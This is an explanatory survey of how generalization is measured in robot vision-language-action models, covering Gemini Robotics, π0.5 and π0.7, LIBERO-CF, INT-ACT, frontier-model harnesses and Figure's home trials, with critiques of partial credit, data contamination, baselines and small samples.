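The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a larger VLA that controls three robots (ALOHA, a two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid) with the same weights. The team tested it on 230 tasks and sorted the generalization tests into four categories. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, and are apparently for ALOHA, the only robot on which the team compared the model with both of its predecessors.

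| Category | What differs from training | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Nothing deliberate | 0.83 |
| Visual | Background, lighting, textures or distracting objects | 0.81 |
| Instruction | Rewording, typing errors, another language or level of detail | 0.76 |
| Task | A new task in a new environment | 0.70 |
| Action | Starting conditions or objects that need an adapted movement | 0.54 |

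The gap between visual and action changes fits the general pattern in the ★-Gen trials. The model also did better on new tasks than on new actions, which is more surprising because the team calls task generalization the most comprehensive category, requiring the other three abilities at once. The most likely explanation is that the action category contains different, harder tasks. The scores therefore show where this model did worst on this benchmark, but not how much a new movement alone lowers its performance.

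"Action generalization" is also narrower than the name suggests. On the Apollo humanoid, it includes putting a flashlight, an orange or a snack bag into a white bag, after training that included putting other objects into the same bag. The robot has to adapt its grasp, but it has already been trained on the basic movement.

Progress scores give partial credit, so a score of 0.54 does not mean that the robot succeeded in 54% of trials. In Apollo's bag tasks, the robot scores 0.5 for picking up the right object, even if the object never reaches the bag, and also for putting the wrong object in the bag. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that the robot completed half its trials and did nothing in the rest, or that it bagged the wrong object every time. In another task, Apollo scores 0.75 for touching the correct traffic cone without lifting it. Partial credit helps developers see improvement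 before a robot can finish a task, but someone who wants to use the robot needs the success rates, which the team plots in an appendix.

The team also tested skills on robots whose own training data didn't include them. ALOHA's data came mostly from tabletop tasks, while the Franka robot's data included hanging tools on a vertical panel and taking them off. The team tested ALOHA on ten tasks based on the Franka data. Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do some of them, whereas models trained on ALOHA data alone did poorly. The tasks were out of distribution relative to ALOHA's data, but the model had trained on similar ones in the Franka data.

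Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the model can control a whole humanoid, for example to carry a watering can from a table to a low shelf, and can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, adds that the model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". Neither page gives scores by category of generalization, so it is unclear whether the weakness in new actions has shrunk.

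Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for the smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself. As the model receives more training data for each task, its success rate rises from 6.7% to 53.3% on SO101, a robot absent from the original training, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on Dexmate, another new robot. The previous version reached only 6.7% on SO101 and 33.3% on Dexmate. These results are good evidence that the new model learns to control an unfamiliar robot faster, but they measure learning from examples rather than zero-shot generalization. The card also lists limited ability to generalize to out-of-distribution tasks as a known limitation.

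### New tasks for π0.7

The most instructive recent case is π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures, videos of people, and web data. Each example could include notes on how fast and how well the robot had done the task, so that the model could learn from poor attempts without imitating them by default.

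The model can also receive subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see when the next step is complete. A separate image model generates them from the instruction and the current view. The image model was trained on web images and videos, so the subgoal images are a second way for web knowledge to reach the robot.

For its tests of new tasks, the team chose things for which it had not deliberately collected robot data. The short ones included:

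- pressing the plunger of a French press
- scooping rice into a rice cooker
- wiping headphones or a ruler with a cloth
- spinning a desk fan or a set of gears

π0.7 could do these without further training, and did about equally well from an instruction or from subgoal images. Across all their tests, Ai and colleagues put success on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot at 60% to 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. This is a much smaller drop than most policies showed on the stricter LIBERO-based benchmarks, though those policies had trained on far less varied data and the tasks were different.

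π0.7 learned from recordings of earlier models' test runs, but its developers excluded every recording from the tasks they used to test generalization. Without this precaution, the company's own testing would gradually have turned unseen tasks into seen ones. The training data could still include similar behavior recorded elsewhere for another purpose.

They also tested instructions that differed from the usual wording, such as asking for the object "I would use to eat soup" or for the fruit on the largest plate. Earlier models from the company managed plain instructions like "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did significantly better on the unusual ones, and subgoal images helped further. The developers explain that they wrote deliberately strange instructions because their data were too broad for them to measure how new an ordinary one was. (They also tried the model in kitchens and bedrooms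 absent from its training data.)

### Folding a shirt with the wrong arms

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding on a light two-armed robot. For one test, the team moved the task to a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms, but no laundry folding on them.

People operating the light robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically instead, which suits the arms' position better. This is a change in behavior, since replaying the movements from the training data would probably have failed.

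To judge how hard the task was, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of controlling robots remotely. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and they had no practice run. Each operator made three attempts.

| | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

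The comparison shows that the task is possible with these arms but not easy, which a success rate alone would not show. It doesn't establish that the model folds as well as a person, because the operators were using unfamiliar, clumsy equipment and would presumably have improved with practice.

The two success rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but the sample is small. If π0.7 also had 30 trials, the real difference could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. A rate of 80.6% is also impossible with 30 trials, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. It would fit 25 successes in 31 trials. This inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion, but it is a reason not to read anything into the 0.6-point difference.

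The company's older models also did well on an easier transfer, setting a table on a robot with no data for that task, because several other robots had practiced it. That test therefore cannot show that π0.7 is better at transferring skills. The models differed more at putting shirts in a paper bag. The light robot had learned to hold the bag open with one arm and fill it with the other, but the test robot had a single, larger arm. π0.7 did the whole task with that arm and significantly outperformed the older models.

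### Putting the dishes in the trash

In the best-designed test in the π0.7 study, Ai and colleagues gave the robot instructions that went against patterns in the company's training data. In that data, clearing a table always meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and they told the robot to do the reverse. In a second task, they told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, whereas the training data showed robots moving food the other way.

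This design deals with the main weakness of tests on familiar scenes, which is that a policy can ignore its instructions and still do well if each scene has a usual task, as on LIBERO. Such a policy does badly when the instruction contradicts the usual task. The table-clearing test uses seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash, and the robot earns a point for each of the 12 objects it puts in the "wrong" bin, as instructed. A robot following its habit would score 0, and one sorting at random would average 6.

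Reversing a task also makes near-duplicates in the training data less worrying. In most generalization tests, an overlooked recording of a similar task makes the test easier, and critics can argue that the robot only remembered it. In a reversed task, similar recordings push the robot toward the wrong action, so a larger dataset may make the test harder to pass. The developers also know exactly what is new, because they know which trained behavior the task reverses.

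π0.7 did significantly better than its two predecessors on both tasks. On the fridge task, it succeeded only with subgoal images, so part of the credit belongs to the image model, which turned the instruction into a picture of the food in the fridge. The scoring of this task is also more forgiving. It gives one point each for opening and closing the two doors, one for removing the plate from the microwave and one for putting it in the fridge. A robot going through its usual routine could earn four of the six points without touching the plate, so partial scores on this task should be compared with four, rather than with zero.

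Two tasks are a small sample, but they show that π0.7 can follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior, which matters in a home where the owner keeps things in unusual places. Neither task requires an unfamiliar movement, so the results do not show whether π0.7 can open a fridge with a new type of latch.

### The sweet potato and the air fryer

In Physical Intelligence's best-known example, a robot uses π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had not collected demonstrations. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot at first received only an instruction to do the task. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

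A person then coached the robot one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and the robot could do the task. The company's earlier models did very poorly with coaching because they could not follow the individual instructions well enough. The developers then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model that chooses the next step. With this model, the robot loaded the air fryer without a person's help about as well as it had with coaching.

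The three results measure different things. The first is a zero-shot test of the whole task, which the robot failed. It is the only one that tests the claim that "the robot can use an appliance it has never seen." In the second, the coach worked out the order of the steps and could see when each was complete, so the robot had to generalize only to the individual steps. In the third, the robot worked alone, but the system had by then trained on this task. The developers still avoided the expense of recording new demonstrations of arm movements.

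Physical Intelligence wanted to know where the model had learned about air fryers. After what it calls a lot of searching, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and data from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a Franka arm. The company judged that these recordings "look quite different" from what its robot did.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The task's scoring has four steps, and each has a counterpart in the training data:

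| Scored step | Closest counterpart in the training data |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | The Franka arm opens the drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Robots pick up many other objects |
| Put it in the air fryer | The Franka arm puts in a bottle |
| Close the air fryer | A robot closes an air fryer in a home |

### Does it matter if the robot is remixing?

Ai and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that their data may well contain related skills and that the model may be "remixing" them, but they argue that this is what compositional generalization means. In their view, it makes little practical difference whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, because either way a user can ask for a task without first collecting data for it.

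This argument is reasonable, and the details partly support it. The DROID clip shows a different robot, so π0.7 could not just replay the arm's movements. It also had to combine opening and loading from one source with closing from another. If the clip had provided a ready-made solution, the robot would probably have done better without coaching.

The opposing worry comes from research on language models, which can appear to solve a problem because the test question, or one very like it, was in their training data. The Decoder draws this comparison with robotics. Exact copies are unlikely in robotics because the camera, the arm and the position of the objects nearly always differ, but a close match still weakens the evidence. If one training clip contains nearly all of a task, success shows that the model can transfer a sequence to another robot, but not that it can work out how to use an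 unfamiliar appliance.

The distinction matters most for predicting what the robot will do next. It makes no difference to someone who only wants a cooked sweet potato, but it does if that person then buys a pressure cooker with a lid that has to be twisted and locked. If π0.7 recombines familiar parts, its chance of success depends on whether its data include a similar twisting movement, and one success with an air fryer is little evidence that they do. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told a reporter that it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from", and equally hard to tell where the model will succeed or fail, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The developers are right that recombination is a valuable ability, but they have not shown how far it extends, which a buyer needs to know.

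### What a search of the training data can settle

Searching the training data can disprove the claim that a model has never seen something if it turns up even one clip of it. A search can also make the claim more precise. For example, "no robot in the data had loaded food into an air fryer, but one had put a bottle in" is more informative than "unseen".

Showing that nothing similar exists is much harder. The labels of both home recordings spell the appliance "airfryer", so a simple text search for "air fryer" would have missed them. Ai and colleagues note that a relevant skill may appear under a different label or incidentally during another task, as when a person loads an air fryer in the background of a cooking video. Searching by image similarity, or with a retrieval tool like RADAR, would find some of these. But someone still has to decide how similar is too similar, as the disagreement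 over the DROID clip shows.

Finding relevant recordings in the training data also doesn't show that the model used them. Testing this directly would mean retraining π0.7 without the air-fryer recordings and coaching it through the task again, which would be very expensive for one appliance. The developers ran a coarser version of this experiment with some of the new short tasks. Removing the most varied fifth of their robot data substantially reduced performance, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. This shows that varied data helped, but near-duplicates could still be the reason, because the most varied fifth is also the most likely to contain recordings of unusual tasks.

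An easier approach is to vary the test. If the robot can load an air fryer with a drawer like the one in the clip but fails with one that opens from the top, it probably depends on that clip or a similar one. It would also help to search the training data before the trials, rather than after a striking success, and to publish the closest recordings for every test task. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing what it found, but it did so for only one example.

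Outsiders could check the air-fryer claim only because DROID is public. They cannot search Physical Intelligence's own recordings, Google DeepMind's robot data or Generalist's half a million hours of data. For models trained on these private datasets, readers have to trust the developer's claim that an object or task was unseen, and even an honest developer may have missed a relevant example.

Outside evaluators can still design tests that depend less on that word. They could build an appliance with a latch that exists nowhere else, so the data could include recordings of similar latches but not of that one. They can also design tasks that reverse common habits, such as putting trash in the trash, which almost every robot dataset presumably shows. Both methods limit how much a forgotten recording could help, though neither reveals what a model has learned from.

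## Baselines and ablations

When a robot succeeds at an unseen task, it is unclear which part of the system made the difference. Researchers can find out by running another method on the same test (a baseline) or by rerunning the system with one part or one kind of data removed (an ablation). Either comparison can mislead if something else also changes.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Suppose a household robot with a language model succeeds in 70% of trials in new kitchens, and a robot without one succeeds in 50%. The language model might explain the 20-point gap, but so might more demonstrations, more varied training scenes, more tuning, an extra camera, or a filter that blocks bad movements. The comparison supports a claim about the language model only if the robots are equal in all these other respects.

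*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compares three VLAs with ACT, a small policy that has no language model. ACT was the most stable in familiar conditions, while π0, one of the VLAs, adapted best to new objects and positions. Both learned each task from the same demonstrations, but π0 had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and ACT started from scratch. π0's advantage could come from its language model, the robot data or its size. The comparison is fair for a buyer, who gets the pretraining whichever explanation is right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

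The drone study had similar problems with randomization and safety filters, since SAGE-LLM's rivals trained on a single layout and flew without its filter.

Unequal tuning of new methods and baselines is hard to spot. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many published methods for training image classifiers to work on new kinds of pictures, such as sketches after training on photographs. When all the methods received the same tuning effort, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as any of them, so much of the apparent progress had come from weak baselines.

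Tuning a method on the test can give it a large lead over a baseline even when it is no better. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, runs 20 trials with each, and reports the best result. If every prompt has a true success rate of 60%, there is a 65% chance that at least one will score 80% or more. A baseline with the same true success rate but only one prompt has about a 5% chance of scoring that high.

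### Four cheap controls

Some controls need no new training and can expose a test that is too easy.

| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Replay one recorded movement | The objects hardly move between trials |
| Remove or scramble the instruction | The scene gives the task away |
| Hide the camera image | The task barely requires sight |
| Give a conventional planner the same information | The task does not require a language model |

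A comparison between a planner and a policy is fair only if both get the same information. A planner that reads exact object positions from the simulator doesn't have to locate the objects visually.

When a control removes an input, a high score is easier to interpret than a low one. A policy that has never received a black image or an empty instruction may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it normally makes little use of images or instructions. A better control replaces the input with another valid one, such as a different instruction that the robot could carry out in the same scene.

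### Robots that follow the scene

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO and also built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that keep LIBERO's scene layouts but have different instructions. For each new instruction, they recorded whether the robot followed it or carried out the task it had been trained to do in that scene.

| Success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
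|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO with instructions | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO without instructions | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| LIBERO-CF, instructed task | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| LIBERO-CF, practiced task instead | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

The results for π0 show why the second test is necessary. Its success rate collapsed without instructions, which suggests that it relies on them. But when it was given a different valid instruction, it completed the practiced task almost five times as often as the instructed one. Some of the collapse must have happened because an empty instruction is unusual input.

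Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% and π0.5 scored 10.2% on the goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. A policy that completed the same task every time would score 10%.

The robots were capable of more than these results suggest. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object the robot had practiced with and left the instructions unchanged. Average success doubled from 20% to 40% because the policies could no longer fall back on their habit of using that object.

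Yu Fang and colleagues then tried to weaken the habit without collecting more demonstrations. Their method computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without).

Suppose the robot would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 4 cm with one. With ω = 1.5, it moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, it moves 8 cm to the right, which may be too far. In the experiments, large values did make the movements less accurate. The better version of the method, which trains a separate policy without language, raised π0.5's success rate on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%.

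The same behavior appeared on a real robot arm. π0.5 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene, then asked for objects that were not in the fine-tuning data. With a cube, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and in 4 of the 5 failures it repeated the behavior it had learned in fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the 50% success rate might conclude that the robot had trouble recognizing or gripping cubes.

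Training a VLA to reason in words does not necessarily improve its actions. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) trained a VLA to write out its solution before moving and, separately, added language training during robot fine-tuning. Neither method reliably got the model to act on what it understood.

### What web data gave π0.5

The most direct way to test whether web knowledge helps a robot is to train it without some of that knowledge. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) compares versions of the model that were each trained without one source of data. In the out-of-distribution test, the robot had to put unfamiliar kinds of objects, specified by name, in a drawer.

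| Training data | In-distribution success | OOD success | OOD instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| No data from the older π0 training set | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| No data from fixed robots in many homes | 57% | 31% | 33% |

Removing web data cost 20 points on unfamiliar objects and almost nothing in-distribution. That is what one would expect if web data mainly teaches the robot what things look like. A training change that simply made the model worse would probably have lowered both scores. (OOD success can exceed in-distribution success because the two tests used different tasks.)

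Robot data contributed more to the model's generalization than web data did, even for unfamiliar objects. Removing the recordings from fixed robots in many homes lowered out-of-distribution success by 63 points.

The ablation also doesn't measure the language model's full contribution. Every version started from a model pretrained on web images and text, so the "no web data" version left out such data only during robot training. A version without web pretraining might have done much worse, as happened with RT-2.

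The announcement doesn't give trial counts, which affect how uncertain the 20-point difference is. If each version had handled 50 objects in independent trials, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 points. With 20 objects each, the interval would include zero.

### Whether a larger language model helps

In the ★-Gen study, Gao and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and compared average success rates on groups of perturbations.

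| Change | Perturbations | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model | Semantic | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.104 |
| More varied robot data | Visual and behavioral | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.028 |
| Questions about pictures added to training | Visual | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| Questions about pictures added to training | Semantic | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.626 |
| Movements encoded in compressed groups | Visual | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.049 |

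The p-value of 0.104 means that if the choice of language model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Success nearly doubled with the larger model in the sample, so the larger model may still be useful. The reported test implies a 95% interval from a loss of 4 or 5 points to a gain of almost 40, so the study was too small to distinguish a worthless change from a very valuable one. The two models also came from different families (a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5), so size was not the only difference.

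The statistically significant results also call for some caution, because two of the p-values are barely under 0.05 and a study that runs several tests has a fair chance of getting one such result by luck. The gain from robot data has the strongest support, and it agrees with the π0.5 ablation.

### The right object and a failed grasp

INT-ACT, the simulated benchmark by Irving Fang and colleagues, has 50 tasks with 72 trials each. It tracks where attempts fail using three rates: how often the robot brings its gripper close to the correct object, how often it grasps the object, and how often it completes the task. The fine-tuned π0 averaged 84.5%, 54.4% and 30.4%. The gap between approaching the correct object and completing the task therefore appears across the benchmark as a whole, not only with new objects.

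Octo Base, an older robot policy that is not built on a vision-language model, scored 41.5%, 14.1% and 2.4%. The researchers take the high rates of correct aim among VLAs as evidence that their web-trained models supply a general sense of what to do. Octo is a weak baseline for this claim, though. It has only 93 million parameters, compared with billions for π0, and it ran without the fine-tuning that π0 received. (Preliminary trials suggested that fine-tuning would not have helped it.)

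The measure of aim is also lenient. A trial counts as correct if the gripper comes near the object at any moment, and the basic scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a robot could do well by going to whatever looks movable. When the researchers added other objects and described the target indirectly, π0's rate of correct aim fell to 38.9%. Asked to move "rabbit's favorite vegetables" with a toy bunny on the table, it often moved something other than the carrot. All the models made many such mistakes when a carton of orange juice was next to an orange.

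PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, showed considerable understanding of similar instructions when questioned directly. Robot training seems to have damaged this ability or disconnected it from the robot's movements.

One INT-ACT result appears to contradict the π0.5 ablation. The version of π0 whose only robot data was Bridge V2 completed 48.9% of trials, while the version with more data completed 30.4%. The results may differ because the value of additional data depends on the test. INT-ACT simulates the robot setup used for Bridge V2, so recordings from other robots may add little or even interfere. π0.5 had to work in new homes, where varied data is more valuable.

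### General-purpose models as a baseline

Until recently, a new vision-language-action model (VLA) only had to outperform older VLAs. In November 2026, two groups reported that general-purpose frontier models did much better than VLAs on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Neither group trained its frontier model on robot demonstrations.

In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected models to robots through Apple's AMP1 harness, the software that passes them sensor readings and carries out their commands. The model writes code that sets the gripper's path, and has to work out for itself how to grasp and place things. With Gemini 4 Argon, the system succeeded in 85.6% of trials, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard and 28.0% for π0.5.

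The team also ran 12 tasks on real arms, using Claude Opus 5.5. AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 30 for π0.5 and 49 for FLUX 3 Action, a related type of policy called a world-action model. The team placed the cameras roughly where the two specialized policies had them in training, so an unfamiliar camera setup is unlikely to explain their failures.

AMP1 had two other advantages, but ablations show that neither comes close to explaining the gap. First, it received depth measurements and exact camera positions, which most VLAs don't use. With color images alone, Opus 5.5 still scored 75.8% on RoboLab-120, down from 82.8%. Second, on the real arms, AMP1 could recover after a collision stopped the robot, whereas a stop ended the trial for the baselines. Without this function, it succeeded in 94 trials instead of 104.

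Speed is a more serious problem. Successful real trials took AMP1 an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning. π0.5 averaged 62 seconds on the trials it completed. The five-minute limit excluded reasoning time, and the simulator paused while the model reasoned. These tests therefore show that frontier models can handle unfamiliar tasks when nothing else moves, but not that they could react to something moving nearby.

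*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) reached 83.3% on the same benchmark with GPT-6 Astra. The harness was developed on 20 of the 120 tasks, which could have inflated the result. But even if it matched its best development score of 96.7% on those 20, it would have averaged about 81% on the other 100, so tuning on those 20 tasks explains little of its lead over VLAs.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score, so a poor result for a frontier model may be due only to a poor harness. In a comparison by Bagherieh and colleagues on the same 30 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% with AMP1 and 25.3% with Astranomy, another group's harness, which limits the model to one small movement at a time and does not let it run code. GPT-6 Astra's score likewise rose from 57.1% in an earlier system to 83.3% in Embo-Harness. Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a far larger effect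 than any change to the harness, because AMP1's score falls from 82.8% with Opus 5.5 to 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5, but their comparison with Astranomy suggests otherwise.

VLA papers should include a general-purpose model with no robot demonstrations as a baseline, run with a competent harness, because a VLA that beats π0.5 on unseen tasks may still do worse than such a model. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), fine-tuned VLAs needed about 30 demonstrations to match the zero-shot success of a general vision-language model. *MotorMind* (2026), from a different laboratory, reports 95% average success for such a model on another real arm. Papers should also report time, because a fast VLA may be the better choice even if it succeeds less often.

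Evaluations of frontier models also need ordinary baselines, such as programs written by human experts. On seven simulated tasks, these programs succeeded in 82.6% of trials, compared with 100% for AMP1. On two household tasks with a mobile robot, the programs succeeded in 54% of trials and AMP1 in 96%. The simulated tasks are evidently easy enough for conventional code to do well. The household tasks are better evidence that the model adds something, although that comparison consists of only 50 trials.

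Combining a language model with a vision-language-action model (VLA) may work best. In Wu and colleagues' development tests, GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 90.0% of trials, compared with 96.7% when a VLA proposed movements for it to refine, a difference of only 4 trials in 60. When GPT-6 Astra could instead hand control to the VLA, it did so too often, and success fell to 58.3%.

### Can benchmark gains verify physical reasoning?

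A position paper from June 2026 argues that success rates cannot answer the question these ablations are trying to settle. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, divide a robot's job into two parts. It has to work out what the instruction means in the scene, and it has to choose movements that suit the weight, friction and shape of the objects. They argue that VLA research assumes

π(action | meaning, physics) ≈ π(action | meaning),

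where π is the policy. In words, once the robot knows what to do, the physical details make little difference to how it should move.

Training on pictures and captions may help a robot recognize objects without helping it handle them. Pictures and captions don't record what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object, and two cups can look identical when one is much heavier. A success rate also combines the two abilities. One robot may always choose the right cup but drop it in 40% of trials, while another never drops a cup but chooses the wrong one in 40%. Both score 60%. If a new model scores 80%, it may be better at recognizing cups, better at handling them, or more familiar with the test scenes.

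Chen and colleagues add that evaluations do not separate web knowledge from robot experience, so the source of an improvement is unknown. They also point out that benchmarks contain only feasible instructions. Scores would therefore not change if robot training destroyed a model's ability to recognize an impossible or unsafe request.

The π0.5 ablations separated web data from robot data a year before the position paper appeared, and found that the two had different effects. The claim that current evaluations control for none of these sources is therefore too strong, though few papers include ablations this expensive.

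INT-ACT partly separates a robot's aim from its execution. Chen and colleagues object that measuring the stages of a task can show where a robot failed but not why, and one of INT-ACT's results supports their objection. When the object to grasp stayed the same and only its destination changed, the rate of successful grasps sometimes shifted by as much as 40%. The grasp should have been identical, so some failed grasps evidently have a cause other than the object's physics.

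Wu and colleagues kept the model and tasks fixed and changed what the model had to output. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43.3% of trials when it could use standard software to convert hand positions into joint angles, and in 20.0% when it had to produce the angles itself. With more reasoning and sharper images, it made smaller errors in locating objects, and task success generally rose too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's strength is mostly in judging where things are. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that understanding meaning and controlling movement are separate abilities in a robot, and it shows that experiments can test them separately.

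The claim that a vision-language model cannot, even in principle, represent hidden physical properties is less convincing. Text contains plenty of information about which materials are heavy or slippery, and a robot can learn more by trying. When a heavy drill slipped from its grip, AMP1 switched to closing the gripper's fingers under the drill's head. In another demonstration, it used a balance scale to sort metal brackets by weight. These are selected examples and don't establish a success rate, but they show that a model trained mostly on text and images can use the results of its own actions.

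None of these ablations changed an object's weight or friction while keeping its appearance and the instruction the same. The ★-Gen taxonomy has a category for this kind of change, but the Bridge V2 study did not test it.

Chen and colleagues propose using properties that can be described in words but aren't visible on camera. For example, a tester could put two identical-looking closed cups on the table, one weighted, and ask for the heavier one. The robot would have to lift both to find out. The tester would record separately whether it chose correctly and whether it then carried the cup without dropping it. A robot that always squeezes as hard as it can would pass the second part with steel cups, so some cups should be thin paper.

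## Trials in unfamiliar homes and by independent evaluators

A laboratory can test separately whether a robot chooses the right cup and whether it carries the cup safely. In a home, the robot has to find the cup and get past the furniture as well as do both of these things, and a mistake at any step can ruin the attempt. Trials in unfamiliar homes are therefore the most direct evidence that a robot works in new homes. They are slow and expensive, so developers run few of them, mostly in homes they chose themselves.

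### Three homes and 104 training locations

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. Wheeled, two-armed robots received short instructions, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and worked out the steps themselves. The team tested three chores (dishes into the sink, an item into a drawer, clothes into a laundry basket), with ten trials of each. The objects were also new, but the training data included all three chores.

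The company reports consistent success on various tasks in each home, but, like Google DeepMind, it gave partial credit. In the drawer task, a robot that opens the drawer, picks up a spoon and drops it scores 50%.

The team ran most comparisons between versions of the model in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where it could repeat a test under the same conditions. Physical Intelligence reports that results there were representative of the real homes, though three homes are enough for only a rough check.

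The team also used the mock rooms to measure how the number of training homes affects performance. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of different examples, so the 104-location version had more varied data but the same amount of it. Average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations, as performance in CoinRun rose with the number of levels. The robot's success rate at picking out one named object from five also rose, faster for familiar categories of object than for unfamiliar ones.

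The most informative comparison is between the version trained in 104 other locations and one trained on data from the test rooms. They did about equally well, so the robot's unfamiliarity with the rooms seems to have hurt its performance little. A score alone could not have shown this, because a low score might mean only that the chores are hard. But the standard evaluation used only about 40 trials per version, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

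The team alternated between versions during testing, so a change in the light or a worn gripper would have affected all of them. It also excluded some trials that it had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. That is reasonable when comparing two models on the same hardware, but breakdowns would also affect anyone who bought the robot.

Physical Intelligence lists unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard to open among persistent problems. If a handle causes the robot to fail in one trial, it will probably do so again in later trials in the same home. For a claim about new homes, this test is therefore closer to a sample of three homes than to a sample of dozens of trials. Even if the robot did well in all three, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of homes where it would do well runs from 44% to 100%.

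The tests of π0.7 covered 14 sequences of instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Ai and colleagues use them as evidence that the model can follow varied, open-ended instructions in new places. The 14 sequences provide some evidence about new instructions, but the claim about new places rests on only six rooms.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in September 2026, ten times as many as in the π0.5 test. The company rented the homes, picked the chores and wrote the success criteria. The counts come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of Figure's write-up.

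| Chore | What counts as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

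Figure's text puts the total without Index at 9%, although the counts give 8.3%.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that "zero-shot" here refers only to the homes and the objects. Figure had already trained a separate policy for each chore on data from other places. It then used one fixed policy per chore in all 30 homes and did not use the test results to choose between versions. These are good precautions against tuning on the test. Adcock's phrase "without any new training" is accurate if it means no training for these homes, but a reader could easily think the robot had never been trained to make a bed.

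Figure also checked that the test objects were new. An AI model compared the toys, towels and bedding with the training data for the chores, and people reviewed the result. PyTorchKR describes no such check against Index, which is the larger and more varied source. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that no test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data. 腾讯科技 reports that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, so 1.90% of one day's data would be about 960 hours. The model may therefore have learned from a great deal of bed-making in homes much like the rented ones.

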